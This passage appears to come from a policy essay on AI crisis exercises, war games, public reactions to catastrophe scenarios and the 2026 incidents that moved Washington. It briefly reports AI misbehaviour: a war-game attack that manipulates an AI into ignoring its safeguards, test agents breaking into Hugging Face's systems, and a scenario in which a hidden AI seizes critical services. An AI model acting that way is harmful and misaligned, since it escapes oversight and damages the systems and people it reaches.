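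The evidence on players' backgrounds is thinner and does not clearly support the second step. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from paired experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that scholars had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. These were mostly survey experiments, and crisis games may work differently. Civilians are not reliably gentler, either. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

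Inviting a few civilians to a militarised exercise may not help much either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer and three colleagues, tested groups for biases that favour hawkish choices, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. It reported that groups were as biased as individuals, and that diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. A regulator might still contribute useful knowledge, such as that the government already has the legal power to inspect a company.

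### Intelligence Rising

The AI race game Intelligence Rising is a useful comparison because most of its players were not security officials. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing it in 2017, and no government commissioned it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Groups such as universities, think tanks and AI companies arranged the rest, and many of them paid for the workshop.

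Four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and a large technology company from each country. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' moves at once, using dice and scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

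Research moves along a "technology tree" towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system must roll dice for its safety. If several teams deploy at the same time, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. With invented odds of 80% for each system, the chance that three systems are all safe is:

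0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

The companies usually raced, and "almost always" did when research was public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give most frequencies in words instead of counts. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology together occurred in only a few games, and defections were common. Facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deployment in almost every game, but no team chose to delay over an imminent safety concern.

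Cooperation helped when it happened, but military conflict never improved an ending. The facilitators associate the best outcomes with early trust-building and agreements that each side could verify. They also recall that pausing research before the most advanced systems existed often led to better results, although no team delayed switching on a finished system.

Players who knew about AI risk, many of whom worked or were training in the field, still produced races and attacks, but the rules may explain much of this. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted, and states could win partly by accumulating hard or cyber power. When countries signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to cheat. Players will cheat more often if the facilitator asks them this. The game's treaties may still resemble real ones, but its results can't establish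 that.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, mainly from their own recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly from Britain and other Western countries and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. When the facilitators report that "China" often behaved responsibly, they are describing how mainly Western players imagined China. The study supports the claim that the game's rules often produce races, but it is poor evidence for how often real governments would race.

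### The 2026 war game for lawmakers

A game for members of Congress in July 2026 matches the critics' description more closely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran it for two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS paid for it from its general funds, according to its *Opening Remarks* (2026), so it was not a government commission. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names five members who took part, three Republicans and two Democrats.

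In the scenario, China starts a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027 and effectively quarantines the island. American intelligence agencies suspect Chinese hackers of attacking ports, railways and airports that the armed forces would need. Some attacks use stolen credentials or interfere with routing systems, and another uses AI to spread misinformation. In the last attack, hackers give an AI system malicious instructions to make it ignore its safeguards. Players had to choose which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

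Two of these three choices concern civilian infrastructure, but all three occur during a military confrontation. A script about AI that nobody controls, or about an accident at an American company, would have raised different questions. The Taiwan setting also made China an opponent from the start, rather than a possible partner in containing the danger.

An AI agent simulated the attacks. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), CSIS had trained it on academic research and public material about American and Chinese cyber strategy. Using an AI agent adds a design choice that human games do not have. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen, whom CSIS lists as a contact for the game, and his colleagues compared several language models and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. Those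 models are now old, but organisers should still test how the agent behaves in other crises before treating its aggression as information about China.

After the game, Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and said he wanted to explore including cyber weapons in military sales to allies. His views predated the game, though it may have strengthened them. In his opening remarks, he had already warned that China was only three to five months behind and that cyberattacks would always lead in a war.

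The committee's later work is mixed. In November 2026 its Republican members introduced a bill to strengthen the cybersecurity work of the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian body. Two days later, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, its chairman and the chairman of the China committee published a report in which they urged the removal of Chinese open-weight AI models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. The inquiry behind the report began in April, three months before the game. The report reflects rivalry with China, but the measure it proposes is a limit on the software that agencies and companies may use.

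The organisers of another Taiwan simulation urged Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without setting off an open military conflict (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

### The case for planning for the worst

People who favour security planning for AI do not usually see themselves as choosing war over regulation. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders should prepare now for decisions that events may force on them, since nobody can know how AI will develop. They cite the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned a president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but had not planned for their worst results. Predd also co-wrote RAND's report on the race to build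 artificial general intelligence.

This is a good argument for contingency plans, whether or not they involve force. But the three examples all come from war, terrorism and revolution, and the choice of examples affects who seems suited to take charge. Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis also upset national plans, and including them would have pointed readers towards health agencies and bank regulators.

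Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, go further and recommend viewing AI "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which had Pentagon contracts. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

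Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made a bid for sole control, its rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of its model and, if necessary, attack its data centres physically. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what the data centres are doing. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and staying competitive by making chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces.

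Some of this is plainly militarised, but tracking chips, securing companies' models and setting legal duties for AI agents are civilian regulation. Hendrycks and colleagues show that a security argument can lead to both military and civilian measures, which weakens the claim that such framing allows only military responses.

Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly attack its proposal for deterrence. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts much of the rest but thinks the threat depends on common knowledge that states lack. Each state must believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it, and would risk a war to stop it. The precedent of North Korea is discouraging, because it gambled correctly that nobody would use enough force to prevent it from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage might also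 delay a project by only a few months.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds, loses L if a rival stops it, and thinks the chance of being stopped is *p*. It will hold back only if:

*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × G, which means *p* > G ÷ (G + L).

If the prize looks ten times as large as the loss, *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. But a rival has to detect the project, decide to act and then succeed. With invented chances of 80%, 50% and 70% for these steps, *p* is only 28%. Threatening a wider war makes L much larger and so lowers the required *p*, but it may also make the rival less willing to carry out the threat.

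The Intelligence Rising games give another reason for doubt. In these games, attacks by the side that had fallen behind were among the most common routes to disaster, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues grew more worried about such attacks over the years. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. A deterrent works when nobody has to use it, so the two views are compatible, but anyone who proposes this deterrent should explain why a real state that had fallen behind would be more restrained than the players.

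### Talks between the United States and China

Security concerns about AI also led the United States and China to cooperate by agreeing to talks. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, and announcing talks is much easier than agreeing on limits.

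No public evidence links this decision to a scenario, although RAND's players had requested a similar channel. In November Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, called for permanent talks. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports his reason, which was that China's leaders do not want rogue AI agents hacking their water authorities either. This is security language about a danger that both countries face. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned similarly when they set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Whether a scenario presents the rival as the threat or as another victim of it may matter more than whether anyone uses the word "security".

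### Designing exercises against the bias

Organisers could vary the cause of the catastrophe, randomly assigning groups to scenarios that blame a foreign state, a company's accident or an AI system acting alone. If players asked for troops in every scenario, that would suggest a habit of choosing military responses rather than a reaction to China. Organisers could also prepare the civilian options as thoroughly as the military ones, such as by working out who would inspect a data centre and under what law.

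Organisers could also start the scenario a year before the crisis, when regulation and treaties are still possible. Inviting regulators and engineers might help too, if they have powers and knowledge that the other players lack. The experiments by Kertzer and colleagues suggest that diversity alone may not help much.

No published trial seems to have tested any of these changes in an AI crisis exercise. Intelligence Rising may already have produced some relevant data. In 2023 its designers added a "policy tree", which sets out ways of governing advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out research, but they left the games that used it out of their study. Comparing games with and without the policy tree would show whether players raced less when they could see worked-out policies. The players and the state of AI also changed over those years, so a fair test would randomly assign the policy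 tree to half of the next games.

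## Do catastrophe scenarios engage the public?

Catastrophe scenarios can make people more worried about a danger, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that they change which policies people support or what people do. Governments have also been slow to publish their exercises and have seldom let the public contribute to them. They can publish sooner or invite contributions, but that won't help much if readers come away frightened, bored or distrustful.

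### What governments publish, and when

| Exercise or study | Work done | Report published | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Alice (UK, coronavirus) | February 2016 | October 2021 | Freedom of information request |
| Exercise Cygnus (UK, influenza) | October 2016 | October 2020 | Leak, information request and legal action |
| Crimson Contagion (US, influenza) | January–August 2019 | September 2020 | Freedom of information request |
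| First British AI scenarios | By January 2024 | April 2025 | Government's own decision |
| Fifth asteroid exercise (US) | April 2024 | June 2024 | Government's own decision |
| Exercise Pegasus (UK, enterovirus) | From September 2025 | Due in winter 2026–27 | Promised in advance |
| Second British AI scenarios | June 2026 | June 2026 | Government's own decision |

The three reports that governments did not release voluntarily all recorded serious weaknesses in the state's own arrangements. The asteroid exercise also found gaps, but NASA would not be blamed for an asteroid, and it released a summary within about three months. Seven cases can't prove that embarrassment causes delay, but it probably plays some part.

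The UK government had already discussed possible AI futures in its October 2023 paper, though without full narratives, so the long wait for the first AI scenarios is less serious than it looks.

Freedom of information laws are a poor substitute for routine publication, because people have to know an exercise took place before they can ask for the report. Very few people outside government had heard of Exercise Alice before the pandemic. A public list of exercises, with the date, sponsor and expected publication date of each, would solve this without revealing anything sensitive.

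### The 32 people who discussed Britain's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science consulted the public about its first AI scenarios. It commissioned Thinks, a research company, to run workshops with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, choosing them for their varied backgrounds and opinions of AI. Each person attended one workshop face to face and one online.

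In the first workshop, participants ranked four factors in the future of AI: safety, capability, how widely people use it, and constraints such as regulation. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed how plausible, risky or promising each one was, and revisited their rankings. In the second workshop, they checked the researchers' analysis of what they had said and discussed who should do what.

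Participants agreed that safety measures should come before new capabilities, though they wanted AI capable enough to be useful. Their main fears were mass unemployment, unfairly shared gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and human contact. They expected older people to find it hardest to adapt. They thought the government and regulators were responsible for keeping AI safe and for protecting jobs, and some wanted taxes to pay for retraining.

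Participants preferred "AI Disappoints", the scenario in which progress is slow. One liked that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" frightening and chaotic but largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting to happen. "AI 'Wild West'" made them feel powerless over how companies and governments would develop and regulate the technology. They had trouble picturing "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", and they may have expressed fear most openly about it.

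The scenarios held these participants' interest but also alarmed them, partly because the office had deliberately left out any largely benign future and the facilitators reminded participants of this throughout. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the scenarios did not create all of the worry.

The results are weak evidence of how common these views are in Britain, since 32 people are far too few for a reliable percentage. The workshops were meant to explore people's reasons, and they did so reasonably well. The office acknowledged that it had worked faster and on a smaller scale than it wanted. Experts told it that the government would need large-scale public deliberation to develop rules for AI safety.

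The workshops do not seem to have altered the scenarios. The office describes input only from experts in its account of the method, and members of the public reacted to scenarios that already existed. The office did report their views among its key findings, but it treated the public mainly as people to reassure when it advised policymakers to explain safety measures in accessible terms.

By contrast, one of the five uncertainties in the scenarios themselves included whether government and business would seek or ignore the public's views on how to use AI. The office assumed that seeking those views would improve public sentiment and that ignoring them would worsen it.

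For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science rewrote its evidence using desk research, expert workshops and peer review. It did not mention the public workshops when explaining how each new scenario differed from the old one. It replaced "AI Disappoints", the participants' favourite, with "Slow Burn" because it thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. This was a legitimate reason, since scenarios should not be made more pleasant to suit public preferences. But the public could still have influenced which consequences the new scenarios examined, such as loneliness or the loss of skills.

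### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did to its audience

The best evidence on how a large audience responds to a catastrophe story comes from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film that no government commissioned. It opened in May 2004, three months after newspapers presented the Pentagon's climate study as a suppressed prediction. In both the film and the study, the Atlantic circulation fails and the north freezes, but in the film this takes days rather than years.

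Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies how people perceive risk, surveyed 529 American adults after the film's release, of whom 139 had seen it. He found that 83% of viewers were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers also thought several effects of global warming on the United States were more likely. They were more inclined to think the climate can suddenly tip into a different state, and more willing to take personal or political action.

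This difference of 11 percentage points is probably too high as an estimate of the film's effect, because people who are already worried about the climate may be likelier to buy a ticket. About a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole difference, national concern would have risen by only about one point:

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points.

Leiserowitz counted more than ten times as much news coverage of the film as of the IPCC's major 2001 report.

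A British study by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, published in 2006, found more mixed effects. After seeing the film, cinema audiences in Norwich were more concerned about climate change and other environmental dangers, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than before. They also had trouble separating the science from the drama. Many said they were motivated to act but did not know what they could do.

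An official scenario could easily have the same problem. Readers who notice one absurd detail may discount the plausible parts too. The Pentagon study was vulnerable to this because it put a real mechanism and a speculative series of wars on the same timetable.

### Security, health and the environment

People also respond to the kind of danger a story describes. In 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,127 Americans each read one of three versions of a news article about climate change. One version presented climate change as a threat to the environment, one as a threat to public health, and one as a threat to national security.

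The public health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security version made some readers angry, particularly those who already doubted or dismissed climate change, and Myers and colleagues suggested that it might backfire with this group. But the experiment measured readers' immediate emotions, and anger at an article does not always reduce support for a policy. It also tested only one article for each theme, so the wording of each article could explain some of the difference.

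The result suggests testing two AI scenarios based on the same events, one about hospitals or water supplies and the other about a race with China. It does not show which would work better, because Americans' views on climate change in 2012 may have followed party lines more closely than their views on AI do.

### When does fear work?

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by emphasising the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. Critics often claim that such messages backfire because frightened people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this claim by combining results from 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

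On average, fear appeals had a small but real effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the desired direction. If responses follow a normal curve, about 61% of the people who saw a fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the appeals had no effect.

Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message included an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that the action will work. Messages without one still had some benefit on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore rejected the claim that fear backfires unless people are told what they can do, and accepted the weaker claim that telling them makes the appeal more effective. Fear appeals also worked better when they portrayed the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they asked for something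 people do once, such as getting a vaccination, instead of a lasting change of habit.

Other researchers are less confident. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this result with a 2013 analysis of six studies, which found that threats had an effect only when people felt able to respond. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* reports a growing consensus against fear appeals among health researchers, who often get better results by building people's confidence that they can protect themselves. The disagreement is partly about which studies to count, and a review of six studies is less precise than one of 127 articles. Both sides agree that health messages should include what people can do.

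The more serious doubt is whether fear changes behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

Most government scenarios do not ask the public to do anything, so they are not fear appeals in this sense. "Take-Off" describes a hidden AI system that may be gaining control of critical services, but gives readers no advice about it. This is understandable, because officials wrote it for other officials, but it makes the scenario a poor tool for engaging anyone else. California's ShakeOut drill, by contrast, gave millions of people a frightening earthquake scenario and one simple response to practise, which was to drop, take cover and hold on.

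There may be no equally simple instruction for loss of control of AI. Households could still prepare for possible consequences, for instance by keeping some cash and water in case payment systems and utilities fail. Citizens can also respond to a consultation or question a candidate, but these actions work more slowly and less reliably than crawling under a table.

### A Harvard audience in March 2026

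Very little research measures how the public reacts to arguments about catastrophic AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

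About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceeded largely without outside interference. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their answer and six lowered it.

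The change depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The Harvard audience was hardly typical. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about outside interference, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors. People may have given higher numbers because they had just heard an hour of discussion and could guess what he hoped for,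 though their answers were anonymous.

The survey is reasonable evidence that a live discussion can shift the stated beliefs of interested newcomers the same evening. Its results cannot be applied to a government scenario, because the audience mostly heard an advocate argue for a conclusion and could question that advocate.

### The As-If Machine

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two much stronger experiments, though neither was about AI risk. They used a system in which AI helps people write stories about their own lives under a possible policy future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The system then writes the opening of an event in that person's life, predicts the consequences and plans a plot. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, and can accept or reject short suggestions from the system.

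The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, used a scenario in which cuts to science funding left the participant waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. The second, with 894, used one about a cyberattack on satellites. In each, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write about the policy issue with the system, to read an expert's story on the same issue, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

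| Advantage of co-writing about the issue, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The risk feels close, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The risk feels close, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

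Co-writing made both risks feel closer by a similar amount, but changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest people had firmer views about science funding, which had received roughly 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. If so, AI in late 2026 may resemble science funding more than satellites, because people have heard about it constantly and many have made up their minds.

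The people who only read a story are more relevant to official scenarios. In the satellite experiment they read a scenario from a NATO workshop, which is fairly close to the kind of text a government might publish. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of what reading it achieved over unrelated writing:

- Closeness: 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52 standard deviations.
- Policy support: 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13 standard deviations.

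The NATO scenario made the danger feel much closer but barely changed support for policy. With about 300 people in each group, a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

Participants also had useful complaints. Some found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others rejected the 14-month wait, although that detail helped many people imagine the problem. Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Scenario writers could reduce this last problem by showing which decision led to the predicament and who could have decided differently.

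Neither study shows that an official AI scenario would have the same effect. Participants in the experiments received a story about themselves and had to pay attention to it, while most people would see "Take-Off" only as a headline, if at all. RAND's games on hostile influence campaigns pointed to existing distrust of government and AI companies, and distrustful readers who know that a government wrote the scenario may wonder what it is meant to justify. Both studies measured people's answers immediately afterwards, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted.

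The missing experiment on public engagement would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign members of the public to read a summary of "Take-Off", the same summary plus practical steps for citizens, or an unrelated text, then measure their worry, trust and policy support immediately and again a month later. They could also offer people a free copy of the full scenario and count how many open it, which would give some evidence of whether it bores them.

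### How Event 201 became a conspiracy theory

Event 201 shows that an open exercise can attract unwelcome public attention. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It was not a government exercise, though the fifteen players included serving health officials from the United States and China.

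In the Event 201 scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs and then to people in Brazil, and kills 65 million people within 18 months. The organisers broadcast the exercise online and published the videos. About ten weeks later, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. By late January 2020, people on social media were claiming that the organisers had predicted the pandemic or planned it. The Johns Hopkins centre stated on 24 January that the exercise had not been a prediction and that the centre was not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus. The claims continued, and *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, a conspiracy film released that August, used the exercise as evidence.

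The choice of virus was not suspicious, because SARS and MERS were both caused by coronaviruses and a third coronavirus was an obvious candidate for the next pandemic. The timing is also less remarkable than it seems, because people notice the exercise that resembles the outbreak and forget the rest. If organisations around the world held ten pandemic exercises a year (an invented number) at random times, the most recent one before any given outbreak would have taken place about five weeks earlier on average (52 ÷ 10 ≈ 5).

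In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held an exercise in which an engineered monkeypox virus begins to spread in May 2022. A real mpox outbreak became known that month, and similar accusations followed.

Event 201's players discussed misinformation at length, and the organisers later recommended that governments and companies prepare to counter it, but the exercise itself still became a target of misinformation. Because it was public, conspiracy theorists had plenty of video to edit. Secrecy would not have been a reliable defence, however. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2021 book about Anthony Fauci treats a series of pandemic exercises as sinister, including Crimson Contagion, which was closed to the public.

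The same could easily happen to an AI exercise. If officials rehearse a fictional AI attack on a power grid and a real one follows a month later, some people will say that the government arranged it. On the day of the exercise, organisers could prepare for such claims by publishing the names of the funders, the reasons for choosing the scenario and a list of earlier exercises. This would probably not persuade committed believers, but it would give journalists and curious readers better information than a denial issued months later.

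### The case for closed exercises

Officials have several reasons to play in private, and some are better than others.

- **Security.** A report that lists which networks cannot be restored, or how long a port would stay closed, could help an attacker. This is a strong reason for secrecy about some details of cyber exercises, including those about AI. It is much weaker for influenza, since a virus cannot read an after-action report.
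- **Candour.** Players may be less willing to admit ignorance or try an unpopular idea if they expect to see it in a newspaper. This is plausible, and organisers can mostly deal with it by withholding names and transcripts while publishing the findings.
- **Diplomacy.** An exercise that names a real country as the attacker may offend it. Organisers can invent a country, as Pegasus did with its fictional island, although players may then ignore some of the difficulties of dealing with the real one.
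- **Unfinished policy.** Ministers may want to consider a weakness before they have to answer questions about it. Britain's health department refused requests for the Cygnus report on the ground that it was informing policy still in development. A delay of several months is easy to defend on this basis, but four years is not.
- **Public alarm.** Officials sometimes fear that frightening figures will cause panic. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and disaster researchers have generally found mass panic to be rare. This is the weakest of the five reasons, though the evidence concerns health messages more than secret government plans.

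The argument for secrecy therefore justifies withholding only particular details, for a limited time. It does not justify hiding that an exercise took place or that it found a country unprepared. Care homes never heard about the weaknesses found in Cygnus, and this harmed them much more than a few bad headlines would have harmed ministers.

A sensible rule would be to announce the exercise, its sponsor and its general subject on the day it takes place, and to publish the findings within a few months, with a named official responsible for each correction. An independent reviewer could check what the government removed. For AI exercises, the reviewer would also have to consider participating companies' commercial secrets. These are a reason to withhold a model's technical details, but not the fact that it failed to shut down.

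### Asking the public who should get the vaccine

A government can involve people much more usefully by asking them to help with a decision that depends on values. In 2005, US health authorities had to plan for an influenza pandemic in which vaccine would be scarce for many months. Scientists could estimate how many deaths each plan would prevent, but they had no special authority to say whether saving the most lives mattered more than keeping essential services running.

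The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several partners supported a project to consult the public on the goals of an influenza vaccination programme. The Keystone Center, a non-profit that specialises in resolving policy disputes, held meetings with roughly 250 citizens in Georgia, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon, and separate meetings with a smaller group from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Participants learned about influenza, questioned experts, and discussed and ranked the possible goals.

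The citizens and the organisations largely agreed. Their first goal was to keep society functioning by protecting people who provide essential services, and their second was to reduce deaths and hospital admissions among those most at risk. They had little enthusiasm for a lottery, serving people in order of arrival, or putting the young first.

This differed from the advice of the government's expert committees, which had focused on reducing illness and death and ranked many essential workers lower. The government's plan of November 2005 kept the experts' ranking as a starting point but acknowledged the public's view. In 2008, after further public meetings, the government issued new guidance that gave emergency services and other essential workers much higher priority in a severe pandemic.

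Security officials and the industries concerned also wanted essential workers protected, so the meetings were not the only reason for the change. The guidance never had a full test. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than the one it assumed and hit younger people hardest, so officials used a different order. The 250 participants had agreed to give up their time, and may have been more public-spirited than their neighbours. Still, their ranking was recorded before the policy moved towards it, and no one can show the same for the workshops on Britain's AI scenarios.

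The difference in design probably mattered more than the difference in size. The American participants had to choose between a few options, and an official body was waiting for their answer. The British participants discussed how they felt about five futures that officials had already written. Planners for an AI emergency must settle similar questions of value, such as which services to restore first, or how much disruption people would accept to shut down a system that might be dangerous. A government could put those questions to several hundred citizens before its next exercise and give their answers to the players.

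## Do scenarios or real incidents move AI policy?

In 2026, real events did much more than scenarios to put AI on the agenda in Washington. The officials who opened investigations or promised laws mainly cited a cyberattack by AI agents, a researcher's resignation and a government test of chatbots. Published accounts of their statements mention no scenario study or exercise. But the White House had started to act in the spring, before the attack, because of what a new AI model could do. By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response to any of these developments.

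### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials and companies have no time to agree on a reassuring account before the public hears the news.

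Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect on policy depended on who was ready to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers were well organised and used each large earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

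Proposals drafted before a disaster can shape the law that follows it, as happened with oil spills. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over a general law on spills, partly because members disagreed about whether federal limits on liability should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The spill broke the deadlock, but much of the act came from earlier bills.

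This research suggests that real harm from AI will influence the policy agenda more than imagined harm, and that existing proposals will shape the law. The first claim goes beyond Birkland's evidence, since he compared disasters with one another and not with exercises. His definition also blurs the line between real and imagined harm, because an event can meet it by showing that a worse one is possible. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it changed how the United States regulated reactors.

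### From Hugging Face to the new Congress

On 11–13 July 2026, about a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanger and Volz describe what followed in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. This appears to be the letter from AI company employees that other writers mention. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that it and OpenAI were speeding towards systems that could "hack anything". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

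The official reactions came quickly after that.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Cause that its sponsors named |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiate a bipartisan safety bill | Largely Coxon's resignation, according to unnamed sources |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley's plan to investigate OpenAI becomes public | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents of models "going rogue" |
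| 29 September | President Trump and executives of six companies sign a voluntary accord | None in the quoted text, though it mentions unintended hacking |
| 30 September | Hawley's Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI | Cyberattacks attributed to AI agents, some on government agencies |
| About 1 October | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announce an AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents, which the bill would penalise |
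| 18 November | Senator Maggie Hassan promises early hearings and legislation | A test of chatbots that she had requested |

The first two entries come from LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His later article, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes the hearing and the bill that Hawley and Murphy planned.

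The accord is the hardest of these actions to trace to a cause. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it at length. The signers promise internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. They also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That phrase seems unlikely in a document from a year earlier, so the summer's incidents probably shaped it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

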